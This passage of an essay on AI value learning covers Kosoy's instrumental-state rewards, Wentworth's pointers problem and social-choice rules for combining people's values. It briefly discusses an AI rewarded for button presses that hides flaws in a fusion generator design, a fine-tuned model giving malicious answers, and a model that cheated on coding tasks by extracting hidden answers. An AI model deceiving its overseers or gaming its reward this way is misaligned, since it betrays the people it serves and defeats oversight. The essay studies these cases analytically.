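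Her solution is to attach rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies how likely every sequence of observations would be under every course of action the agent could take. If no experiment could distinguish two situations, they are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. The reward function must also be continuous and affine, which means that for any two instrumental states x and y,

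r(px + (1 − p)y) = p × r(x) + (1 − p) × r(y)

A mixture of x and y should have the same value as a lottery between them, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from the lottery.

Kosoy proves that for every reward function of this kind, there is an experiment that always ends eventually and whose average result equals the reward at the moment it began. Running the experiment may still reduce the reward. In her example, an agent that wants paperclips uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin the paperclips. The agent should therefore look occasionally to learn which levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed, even though it then can't see the paperclips.

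An agent can also observe the full state and still not know what is valuable. A robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which metal each ball is made of, but must weigh some to find out which metal is heavier. For cases like this, where the agent observes the state and never makes an irreversible mistake, Kosoy derives an upper limit on regret.

Instrumental states don't depend on any one model, so a reward function over them applies in every ontology without translation. But people's values are defined in their own ontology, so somebody must first extend them to all instrumental states. Kosoy suggests choosing the extension with the shortest description, and leaves the details to future research. Approximating rewards can be risky. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) shows that the best policy can change when models made only of predictions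 about observations approximate rewards that depend on hidden states.

The theory fits some human values well. In another of Kosoy's examples, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She may never see the result, but someone could check it. The theory does not cover caring about the moods of a deity if those moods affect nothing. It is harder to apply to a child who prefers a blanket to its perfect copy. If swapping the two left no trace, both are the same instrumental state. Kosoy also considers "semi-instrumental" rewards, which depend on the agent's past observations too, so a child who watched the swap could still value the original. But if the child loses track of which is which, it may never again be possible to estimate the reward.

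Death is a more serious problem because an agent that has stopped observing anything is in a single instrumental state with a fixed reward, whatever happens to everyone else. The theory therefore can't easily represent a robot bodyguard that would block a bullet to save its client, or a parent who cares what happens to their children after the parent's own death. Kosoy acknowledges the problem. Allowing unobservable rewards would solve it, but would mean giving up the guarantees about learning.

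### Doing better with the same prior

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should use the valuer's prior, because running the AI should be rational from the valuer's point of view. But to infer someone's prior and utility function from their behaviour, we have to suppose that they act nearly optimally by their own prior. Kosoy finds it unclear how an AI with the same prior and goal could then do any better than they do.

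She answers that the AI has different sensors and can take different actions. It might read satellite images or operate a pump. It might also have a programmable computer, which she treats as one more piece of equipment. The AI chooses a program, runs it and treats the output as an observation. Being smarter than the valuer is then a special case of being better equipped. In the marsh example, the forecasting program's prediction was new evidence of this kind, and the valuer's prior determined how much it counted.

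This resolves the puzzle in theory, but it requires the valuer's prior to contain reasonable expectations about the output of programs the valuer could never run or understand. The assumption that the valuer behaves nearly optimally is also doubtful, because people often act from habit or plan with a simplified picture of their situation. Relaxing that assumption would make it easier for the AI to outdo the valuer but harder to infer the valuer's prior.

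Kosoy has since described a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* presents it as a hypothesized way to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. The protocol builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which utility can also depend on latent variables. In her review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy was unsure whether that theory could reasonably be applied to humans.

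Other recent work studies agents that sometimes can't see their rewards, for example because seeing them requires asking a human. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues) introduced a framework for such cases. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) points out that popular exploration methods rely on optimism about untried actions, which can lead an agent astray if some rewards never become visible to correct that optimism. Early work on the framework used problems small enough to list every state in a table. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) moves beyond such problems with agents that learn a model of the reward, so they can generalize from states where they see it to states where they don't. These methods could help an AI decide when a question is worth asking, but they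 assume that the reward is already a function of states in the agent's own model, so they don't help it interpret an answer about a curse.

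## What this framing adds to ontology identification

Years before Wentworth's essay, other researchers had asked how an AI could keep pursuing a goal when its model of the world no longer contained the things the goal mentioned. Comparing his version with two earlier ones helps show which parts are new. It also helps in assessing the objection that a capable AI will simply understand what people mean, an objection that has grown stronger since 2020.

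### Three versions of the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of a diamond maximizer, an AI whose designer has unlimited computing power and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is far easier to define than human welfare, since it is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the AI starts with a theory in which atoms are indivisible and carbon is one of the basic kinds. It then learns that atoms have nuclei, and that most carbon nuclei contain six neutrons but a few contain eight and eventually decay into nitrogen. The designer's definition leaves open whether diamond made from the unstable kind counts, but the designer can decide and add a line to the definition.

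In de Blanc's version of the problem, an agent's goal refers to its own ontology, which the agent then replaces with a better one. In Wentworth's version, the valuer and the AI have different models from the start, and the values depend on variables in the valuer's model, so the problem arises even if neither model changes.

| | Diamond maximizer | De Blanc's agent | Wentworth's valuer |
|---|---|---|---|
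| Whose variable is it? | The designer's | The agent's own | The valuer's |
| Who changes models? | The AI, as its physics improves | The agent | Possibly nobody |
| What counts as success? | The AI makes what the designer would call diamond | The old goal gives sensible choices in the new model | The AI serves whatever the valuer's variables refer to, if they refer to anything |

De Blanc's agent has both models and can compare them entry by entry. In Wentworth's framing, an AI that serves a person has only its own model and has to infer the person's model from their behaviour, what they can report about their own thinking, and perhaps measurements of their brain.

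This framing also makes the person's own mistakes part of the problem. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had warned that a person's value function is a latent variable in the AI's model of that person, so an AI that models people badly may infer the wrong values. Wentworth thinks the inputs to the value function are also latent variables, in the person's model, so errors in that model cause trouble even if the AI's own model is perfect. The designer of the diamond maximizer can redefine carbon as any atom with six protons, but if the designer of an assistant redefined the villager's curse as ticks in the long grass, the villager might not accept that ticks were what they had been worried about.

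Success is also harder to define. A jeweller could inspect the diamond maximizer's output, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI has learned a person's values, and some of the inputs to those values may not exist. Wentworth says we don't yet understand the "type signature" of our values, a programming term for the kinds of input a function takes and the kinds of output it returns.

In her review of the essay, Kosoy called its question important but not that novel. She considered it very similar to de Blanc's, except that de Blanc uses states and observations instead of a causal graph, and has one agent change its ontology, while Wentworth translates from a person to an AI. She allowed that causal graphs may be a better approach but said the essay does little to show it. She still expected many readers to benefit from another explanation of the problem. Demski, who was more impressed,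 thought Wentworth had found a new and better way to present the problem, as a direct conflict between caring about variables in a model and caring about how things actually are.

Kosoy seems right about the core of the problem. De Blanc's map from states of the AI's model to states of the valuer's model would do the translation that Wentworth wants. But the map gives probabilities for complete states of the valuer's model, and if the valuer believes in ghosts, every complete state includes whether the ghosts are happy. The map therefore always gives some answer about ghosts, however meaningless. Wentworth asks for the counterpart of each variable, "if any", so the result can be that forests have one and ghosts don't. Working with separate variables is also more practical, since a model with only 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion complete states. So the causal graph probably helps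 more than Kosoy suggests, though Wentworth's essay doesn't spell out most of this.

### Understanding a request and acting on it

In a comment on the essay, AI researcher Richard Ngo raised probably the most important objection. He thought a highly capable AI would likely understand what people mean by their words, and even what a more intelligent version of them would want those words to refer to. If so, we can find the variable in the AI's model that corresponds to happiness just by talking about happiness. We would still have to make the AI care about happiness, but Ngo considered that a different problem, which he called the motivation problem, and we don't have to worry about ghosts there.

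Ngo imagined a long conversation with an alien that ends in complete agreement about what "happiness" refers to. The alien may still not care whether people are happy. Ngo argued that if this counts as a pointers problem, it is a very different one from the problem with a child who believes in ghosts.

Wentworth replied that understanding what people mean doesn't ensure that an AI will do it. Suppose developers train an AI to maximize how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design with side effects that the person is unlikely to notice until after pressing the button, because its training rewarded presses rather than good generators. To reward good generators, the developers would need to know which of the AI's internal variables represents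 what the person meant, or have some other way to pick it out.

Ngo answered that this makes a pointer depend on whoever receives it. He described four aliens. One obeys any command it understands, so a precise sentence is enough. Another learns from rewards, a third would need brain surgery to acquire human values, and the last would need thousands of years of selective breeding. If whatever each alien needs counts as a pointer, then "pointer" means a complete plan for alignment. Wentworth thought that the four cases shared the task of specifying what we want without also specifying something else. For instance, a command has to mention everything that the obedient alien wouldn't guess, and rewards must not fit some unwanted behaviour equally well.

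*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* observes that people who discuss the essay often take different problems as the main one, and Ngo and Wentworth seem to be doing so. An AI needs a counterpart to the valuer's variable, its designers need a way to pick out that counterpart in training, and the AI must then act on it. Ngo and Wentworth disagree mainly about whether the second of these belongs with finding the variable or with motivation. Building a diamond maximizer requires all three. Nate Soares, who often uses that example, has complained that people respond to it with training schemes that, for all they know, would make an AI care only a little about diamonds, and only in some situations. He wants to know how to build an AI that cleanly pursues one objective.

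Picking out a variable can be difficult even when the AI has the right concept. Suppose it has one concept for whether a person is better off and another for whether the person will approve, and the two differ in 1% of the cases developers might use for training. If the developers choose 50 cases at random, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them distinguishes the two concepts. They would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Such a case helps only if the person labeling it isn't fooled the way the person in the SmartVault example is.

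Another commenter asked whether training has to be so precise, since the brain's own rewards presumably don't single out people's eventual values either. Wentworth replied that developers still need to know which values they are aiming for. That is true, but the comparison suggests that a crude signal may be enough for a learner that already tends to form the right concepts.

Another reply to Ngo is that an AI and a person may use the same word for different concepts. To find the most efficient fusion generator, an AI might use a deep theory that leaves out most details of construction, while the person's idea of a generator includes being safe to stand next to. Physicists have likewise used "gravity" for rather different things in successive theories. So an AI could discuss generators fluently and still build one that disappoints the person. How much this matters depends on whether real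 AI systems form concepts like ours, and there is now some evidence about that.

### Human concepts in language models

In 2023 a commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that GPT-4 does roughly what people ask. If someone asks a robot controlled by such a model to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table rather than some other butter further away. The commenter thought that the problem of telling an AI what we really mean had "just kinda got solved". But this is evidence about behaviour, and two models can behave alike while having different variables inside.

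Researchers have since looked inside the models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found some internal features specific to each language, but also shared features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the variable and the answer changed too.

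Results like this support Ngo's view that models will contain these variables, at least for concepts that people write about constantly. This is plausible because developers first train language models to predict text, and it is hard to predict what people will write without representing what they are writing about. Training an AI to predict the physical world as accurately as possible might instead lead it away from human concepts. However, "dignity" is a very different concept from "small", and a feature that responds to the right words might not track the right thing in situations nobody has written about.

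Other experiments support Wentworth's reply about training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set, while the original model never did. This effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about its writer's intentions, a hidden variable that a developer who looked only at the code would have missed.

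This also supports Ngo's claim that understanding and motivation are separate. GPT-4o presumably already understood what malice was before the extra training changed how it acted. Similarly, the model that METR caught cheating on coding tasks very likely knew that the people who set them didn't want it to extract the hidden answers.

Anthropic's general explanation, offered in February 2026, is that a language model that learns to predict human writing also learns to simulate the many kinds of character who might have written it, and that later training selects one of these as the assistant users talk to. If so, developers don't have to build a concept of helpfulness from nothing, because the model can already simulate helpful characters and a fairly small amount of training can select them. This would make the work that Ngo and Wentworth classified differently much easier, but not automatic.

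The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 22* quotes Harry Law's more optimistic case for "alignment by default" in models trained on human text. It also questions whether the orthogonality thesis, which says that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, is a good guide to language models. Human writing does make human values unusually accessible to these models, and natural selection, which critics often use as an analogy for training, had no comparable source of information about them. But a model that has learned every human value has also learned about every human vice, and developers add a lot of training that has little to do with imitating people.

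*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay from March 2026, accepts that "helpful" and "harmless" are real concepts in today's models and that developers can select for them without much difficulty. But it judges that relying on a few dozen examples to point a superintelligence towards what people mean by "good" is probably risky. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* similarly argues that nearly all current methods assume a good character already exists somewhere in the model. Asking what Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, would do is excellent advice for problems on a human scale, but the essay expects it to fail for systems far more capable than people.

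If that is right, the pointers problem could recur in a different form. The AI may have exactly our concept of goodness, but that concept may not cover the choices it faces. A plan to redesign an ecosystem could depend on variables that neither Atticus Finch nor anyone else has thought about, so no amount of understanding English would show how a good person weighs them.

A commenter on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* replied that developers don't need examples of good superintelligences in the training text, because they can shape the model's values in advance and those values could continue to guide it as it becomes more capable. Someone else objected that, in this theory, only the characters the model simulates have values. Another reader, commenting on *The Persona Selection Model*, expects large amounts of reinforcement learning to distort the existing character rather than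 switch to a new one. That reader's scenario supposes that a language model's circuitry for recognizing a sandwich probably works much as a person's does. These are opinions and predictions, but if further training can distort a character, any such match that researchers find early on may not last, and they would have to check it again after each stage of training.

### Whether there are definite values to point to

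One commenter on Wentworth's essay denied an assumption behind the dispute so far, that people have definite values for an AI to find. He argued that real people have neither a unique set of true values nor a unique model of the world. In his view, we can describe the same person in several ways, and each description implies somewhat different values. He compared these descriptions to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is much more accurate, but neither is the true fraction, and the better choice depends on the purpose.

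Wentworth agreed that people's preferences are probably a partial order, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent. We can represent such a person by several utility functions, and say that they prefer one option to another only if all the functions agree. Suppose someone wants a friend to be both happy (H) and free (F), but has no settled view about which matters more.

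| What the friend does | H | F | 2H + F | H + 2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a steady job | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Travels for years | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both functions rank the job and the travels above doing neither, so an AI could help with either plan but has no basis for choosing between them. It also can't use either function until it identifies what in its own model corresponds to the friend's happiness and freedom, so partial orders don't help with the pointers problem.

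The same reply works against a more recent version of the objection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no single utility function could capture an organism's values, because they come from many separate mechanisms that evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts. Complexity alone doesn't rule out a utility function, since a function can be complicated and can take context as an input. Conflicts between the mechanisms are a better reason to doubt that a single utility function exists. But the paper also says that these mechanisms distinguish opportunity from danger. An animal has to infer danger from sights and smells, so the mechanisms would still depend on hidden variables.

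Having several descriptions of the same person is harder to deal with. Wentworth gives the example of a robot he has programmed with a utility function. Someone who studied its circuits might attribute different goals to it than someone who studied its code, but "the utility function I programmed" still refers to one definite thing. The example shows that there can be a single right answer despite several descriptions, but not that there is one for people, because nobody programmed a utility function into them.

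A related complaint is that words never refer exactly. A human body gains and loses atoms all the time, so no precise collection of atoms is the valuer's friend. Another commenter concluded that demanding exact referents is a mistake inherited from Plato, and that it is enough if two minds are very likely to agree about nearly every case. Wentworth can accept most of this, since his later results with Lorell allow approximate matches. But people still have to decide which differences are small enough to ignore, which depends on what they care about. People don't care if a friend loses some atoms, but they might care a great deal if a stroke destroys a small part of the friend's brain.

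The commenter who compared values to fractions found his own conclusion somewhat reassuring. If no description of a person is uniquely correct, an AI only needs one that meets certain standards. People can help set these standards, for example by saying which of their habits they regard as biases. Someone who eats too much when tired could ask the AI to treat this as a weakness rather than a preference.

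## Combining the values of people who believe in different things

An AI that serves a household or a town has to combine the values of several people, who may disagree about what exists as well as what they want. Economists and philosophers have studied how to combine preferences since the 1950s. Their clearest results are about people with identical beliefs, and they have written very little about people whose world models contain different variables.

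### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that three conditions, each of which looks mild, force society to add up people's utilities:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences satisfy them too.
- Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society, and if some people prefer A while nobody prefers B, society prefers A. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

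Under these conditions, society's utility for any option A is a weighted sum:

U(A) = w1u1(A) + w2u2(A) + ... + wnun(A)

To see why, suppose a coin toss gives Ann 4 units of utility and Bob none if it lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Each expects 2, so both are indifferent between the toss and getting 2 for certain. Society must then be indifferent too. Because society also maximizes expected utility, the certain option must be worth the average of the two results of the toss. A rule that gave extra credit for equality would rank the certain option higher and break one of the conditions.

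The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets, and people disagree about what it establishes. Harsanyi thought it supported utilitarianism. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, says this may be an overstatement. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The essay argues that people who dislike adding up utilities should come to accept it, because an AI that does anything else could make a choice that is bad for everyone.

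The coin toss works only because Ann and Bob both think the coin is fair. Harsanyi's own proof assumed that probabilities are objective and that everyone knows them.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose Ann and Bob jointly own a grove and must keep or sell it. Selling is worth 0 to both. Ann wants to protect the spirits she thinks live there, but if there are none, she would much rather have the money. Bob would enjoy the grove if it had no spirits, but would hate to live beside it if it did.

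| | Value of keeping if spirits live there | Value of keeping if not | Probability of spirits | Expected value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | −10 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Bob | −10 | 6 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

Ann and Bob both want to keep the grove. But if they assigned the same probability p to the spirits existing, keeping it would be worth 16p − 10 to Ann and 6 − 16p to Bob, which adds up to −4 for any p. An AI that respected their unanimous preference would keep the grove, while one that added up their utilities under any single belief would sell it.

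Unequal weights can solve the problem in this case. If the AI adopted Bob's beliefs and counted his utilities double, keeping the grove would be worth 0.4. In 1995 the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved that if people's beliefs and utilities differ enough, a society that respects unanimous strict preferences across all the choices it might face must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. With the same differences, a society that follows the full Pareto principle has no solution. Broome states a related result, that society can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions only if everyone agrees about the probability of every event.

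Most theorists respond by weakening the Pareto principle. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues for this without relying on the theorem. A preference does not justify anything by itself, so whoever decides for the group has to look at people's reasons, and Ann's and Bob's reasons contradict each other. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. It gives the decision-maker no reason to keep the grove or to sell it. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some expect it to end their traditional way of life, which they would welcome. The others expect it to bring a few conveniences and leave that way of life intact.

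Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker example, a duel. Each man values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects to gain at least 0.1 from fighting (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5), although at least one of them must be badly wrong about his chances.

This is a convincing objection to treating unanimous preference as proof that an option is better for the group, but it does not show that an AI should overrule Ann and Bob. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that what people jointly decide is legitimate because they decided it. Gilboa and his co-authors do not claim that the duel should be stopped. Broome, quoted in *Pareto principle*, calls the principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects people's preferences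 with the general good. He thinks one should connect preferences with what ought to happen, or each person's good with the general good. If the grove belongs to Ann and Bob, their right to decide may be reason enough to keep it, even if an adviser should tell them that they are making a bet with each other.

### Restricting unanimity

The 2004 paper applies the Pareto principle only to lotteries, which it defines as options where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. Gilboa and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a linear combination of people's utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of their probabilities. The result about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, but the result about probabilities is more surprising because the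 condition applies only where people already agree on the probabilities.

With equal weights, society gives the spirits a probability of 0.45. At that probability, keeping the grove is worth −2.8 to Ann and −1.2 to Bob, so society would sell it and consider both better off. The theorem alone does not rule out negative weights or a dictator, though further conditions can.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that even the restricted principle can commit society to a preference that everyone would drop after pooling their private information. Mongin gives an example of misleading agreement about a probability. Suppose 5% of the balls in an urn are white. Ann and Bob each secretly draw a ball and put it back, then estimate the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew black will say 95%, and someone who drew white will say 5%. If both say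 5%, averaging their estimates gives 5%, but both must have drawn white, so the probability is actually 100%.

In *Bayesian Group Belief*, Dietrich (2008) shows how to improve on averaging people's probabilities in simpler cases. If people start from the same prior and learn independent things, one can multiply their probabilities for each hypothesis, divide by the prior once for every person after the first, and rescale the results to sum to 100%. Two people who each moved from 50% to 70% then support a group probability of about 84%, whereas averaging would give 70%.

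Society could also use a set of probabilities instead of one. In the set described by *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), each probability is a weighted average of the probabilities held by society's members. None of these differences matter for the grove as long as Ann and Bob count equally, because the total is −4 for every p. In most real decisions, the total does depend on p.

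Another approach tests the agreement itself and leaves society's beliefs alone. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count unanimity only if some shared belief would lead everyone to the same preference. Ann would keep the grove only if p were above 0.625, and Bob only if it were below 0.375, so their agreement fails the test. If Bob minded spirits less, at −1 instead of −10, any shared belief between 0.625 and about 0.857 would lead both to keep the grove, and their agreement would pass even though they still disagreed about spirits.

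### Why the theorem is weaker in Jeffrey's theory

These repairs assume that someone can separate what people want from what they believe. Economists call an approach ex post if society combines people's utilities for outcomes with its own probabilities, and ex ante if it uses people's own expectations. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018) explains that the two are compatible when the probabilities are given, but not when people have to supply their own.

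Broome argues that the value people place on anything depends on their beliefs, which is a serious objection to the ex post approach. Savage treated "a refreshing swim with friends" as an outcome, but its value depends on the chance of getting cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning. Similarly, the 6 Ann gives a grove with spirits depends on how likely she thinks the spirits are to welcome her protection. An AI that replaced her belief that spirits exist but kept her 6 would still be relying on her other beliefs about them.

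In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of every proposition depends on beliefs in this way. Broome therefore tested Harsanyi's theorem there. He could prove it only with two additional assumptions:

- Independence: however good or bad something is for one person, there is a proposition exactly as good or bad for that person that everyone else finds neutral.
- Unboundedness: everyone's desirabilities extend upwards and downwards without limit.

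Most people rank nuclear war near the bottom. Independence requires an outcome that is just as terrible for Ann but to which Bob and everyone else are indifferent, which Broome finds implausible. He also thinks it would be a large coincidence if everyone's preferences were unbounded.

The proof needs these assumptions because, as in the example of the ancestors' spirits, the same preferences can fit different combinations of beliefs and desirabilities. Savage's theory avoids this by having people rank impossible gambles, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. To write society's desirability as a sum, we have to represent everyone's preferences using the same probabilities. Unboundedness means that the probabilities can't be adjusted, and independence guarantees that there are propositions we can use to show that they're equal.

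Broome found counterexamples in which society's preferences are coherent and respect unanimity but are not a sum. He had expected the extra freedom to help, since a wider choice of functions should make it easier to find some that add up. In one counterexample, two people have different probabilities but always agree on whether a proposition is above or below a certain level of desirability. Society can still respect all their unanimous preferences, so disagreement about probabilities does not always produce the impossibility found in Savage's theory.

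Under a much weaker independence assumption, the quantity that adds up across people is probability times desirability. If everyone measures desirability from the value of the whole, society's product for a proposition is a weighted sum of each person's product. This is less useful to an AI than Harsanyi's formula because it does not separate society's beliefs from its values. Broome suspects that theorists get the stronger result elsewhere only by requiring society to respect unanimity about gambles that could never happen.

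His proof also assumes that everyone has preferences over the same collection of propositions. People who believe in different things may not.

### Someone with no variable for spirits

Suppose that Bob has never heard of spirits. His world model contains trees, shade and land prices, and keeping the grove is worth 4.4 to him for its shade. He and Ann still agree, but it is harder to say whether their agreement is spurious. Mongin at one point considers counting unanimity only when people agree on both probabilities and utilities, and this agreement would not count because their reasons differ. But Bob has no belief about spirits that could contradict Ann's. The agreement also passes the no-betting test, because his preference would be the same at any p. It passes only because he has never considered spirits, and he might feel differently if he did.

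There is little research on combining the values of people who believe in different things. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, remarks that "so little has been written" even about combining their beliefs. Work that also combines their utilities seems even scarcer.

Pettigrew begins with cases where a person hasn't given a probability for something but their other beliefs imply one. Suppose exactly one of three things is true. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and another gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6 and does not mention the third. Averaging the stated numbers yields 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to more than 1. The second expert's probabilities imply 0.2 for the third possibility, so its average should be 0.35. When a person's other beliefs don't determine the missing probabilities, Pettigrew would fill them in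 with the least opinionated ones that fit those beliefs, and then combine everyone's. He proposes this for groups that we treat as single agents, such as scientists who write a paper together.

Dietrich also allows people to differ in what they are aware of. In his example, one juror notices a suspicious smile that the others have no concept of. But every juror must have an opinion about the question the group is deciding, such as whether the defendant is guilty, and Bob has no opinion about spirits.

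*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers groups in which some people prefer an option and the rest reserve judgement, and counts this as a kind of agreement too. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds that such agreement can be superficial when people rely on different priors, and that respecting it would mean ignoring some people's tastes. Neither paper quite describes Bob, because reserving judgement about spirits requires a concept of spirits, which he lacks.

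### Four ways to decide about the grove

An AI could combine people's values by translating them all into one world model, scoring the options for each person in that person's own model, counting only the variables that everyone shares, or letting people bargain over actions. With any of the first three methods, it can calculate a total score for keeping the grove.

| Method | Ann | Bob | Total |
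|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's model, with Ann scored as if there were no spirits | −10 | 4.4 | −5.6 |
| Bob's model, with Ann's preference treated as a taste for groves | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Ann's model, if spirits would make no difference to Bob | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Ann's model, if Bob would dislike spirits as much as in the original example | 0.4 | −4.4 | −4.0 |
| Each person's own model | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
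| Shared variables only | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

**One model for everyone.** The result depends heavily on how the AI translates. If it uses Bob's model, it has to decide what Ann's concern becomes without the spirits, which is the problem of the missing counterpart again. If it uses Ann's model, it has to give Bob a probability that spirits exist. The table follows Pettigrew's method, which gives him the least opinionated probability. This depends on how the model divides the possibilities, not on anything about Bob. If the only possibilities are spirits and no spirits, he gets 0.5, which averages with Ann's 0.8 to give 0.65. If the model distinguishes contented from discontented spirits, he gets two-thirds.

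Inventing Bob's utilities is worse, since the decision depends on them. The AI could instead tell him about spirits and ask what he values. Bradley, in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, argues that when we judge methods of combining opinions, we should consider how public deliberation affects those opinions. Talking to Bob seems the best way to learn his utilities, though raising the subject would influence the values the AI was trying to find out.

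**Using each person's own model** requires no translation between Ann and Bob, and Bob never needs a view about spirits. However, it relies on people's own expectations, so it also leads to approving the duel, and to keeping the grove in the original example, where Ann and Bob agreed for contradictory reasons.

Suppose the AI counts only values that depend on variables both people have. Ann and Bob both have variables for trees, shade and money, but Ann cares about the grove because of the spirits, which only her model includes, so her interest in it adds nothing to the total. If Bob wanted to sell, the AI would sell, however much Ann objected. It could count her distress at losing the grove, since both of them have a variable for distress, but that would still leave out her wish for the spirits to keep their home.

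The political philosopher John Rawls defended a partly similar restriction. He argued that citizens should settle fundamental political questions by reasons that others could reasonably accept, not by appeal to a religious doctrine. Critics reply that such a rule burdens believers more than anyone else, as it does Ann here. Rawls was mainly concerned with laws that a state imposes on everybody, so his argument gives some support to keeping spirits out of the model an AI uses to enforce rules on a town, but much less to ignoring them when the AI helps Ann look after her own property.

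**Bargaining over actions.** Ann and Bob can agree to keep the grove without agreeing on what is in it. They can also make trades. Suppose a path through the trees would raise Bob's value to 6 and cut Ann's to 1. Under John Nash's standard bargaining rule, they would choose the option with the highest product of their gains. The product is 12.3 without the path and 6 with it, so they would leave the grove alone. Ann and Bob can use this rule without comparing their units of value or adopting each other's ontology.

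Bargaining works well for things people understand and can refuse. It works less well when they are unaware of what is at stake, and an AI that knows more than both parties could influence the bargain by choosing how to describe the actions. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2023), a preliminary paper on designing rules for group decisions, studies a related difficulty. An organizer can hardly promise particular outcomes for concerns he has not thought of, but he can promise that the result will be efficient given what people are aware of by the end. For the grove, this would mean agreeing on a procedure before anyone had mentioned spirits.

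### Giving weight to whoever predicts well

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two people with different beliefs and utility functions who build a machine to act for both of them over a long period. He asks which of the machine's policies are Pareto optimal when each person judges them by their own beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other.

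Such a policy maximizes a weighted sum of what each person expects. To see what happens over time, split Ann's expectation according to what the machine might observe first:

E_A[u_A] = the sum over all o of P_A(o) × E_A[u_A | o]

Bob's expectation splits the same way. Once the machine has observed a particular o, the part of the weighted sum that it can still affect is

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[u_A | o] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[u_B | o]

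The machine should therefore act as though it had multiplied each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine observed. If the two people have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and their ratio stays fixed. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) derives Harsanyi's fixed weights from this special case. In 2018 Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell developed the idea further as negotiable reinforcement learning and tried a simple agent of this kind in a small simulated environment.

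Suppose Ann gives a good harvest a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.3. If they start with equal weights, the ratio of their weights becomes 3 to 1 in Ann's favour after a good harvest and 7 to 1 in Bob's favour after a bad one. This amounts to betting their influence on the harvest, and both have reason to accept the bet beforehand. Suppose whoever controls the machine next year gets 1 unit of utility and the other gets nothing. If a coin toss decides, each expects 0.5. If Ann gets control after a good harvest and Bob after a bad one, she expects 0.9 and he expects 0.7.

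This rule works without a shared ontology, because each person needs only a model that assigns probabilities to the machine's inputs and a utility function over that model. Believing in spirits does not by itself reduce Ann's weight. If the spirits make no difference to anything the machine can observe, Ann and Bob can predict its inputs equally well, so their weights stay the same. The machine would go on protecting the grove for her as though spirits were 80% likely, since no observation could change that probability.

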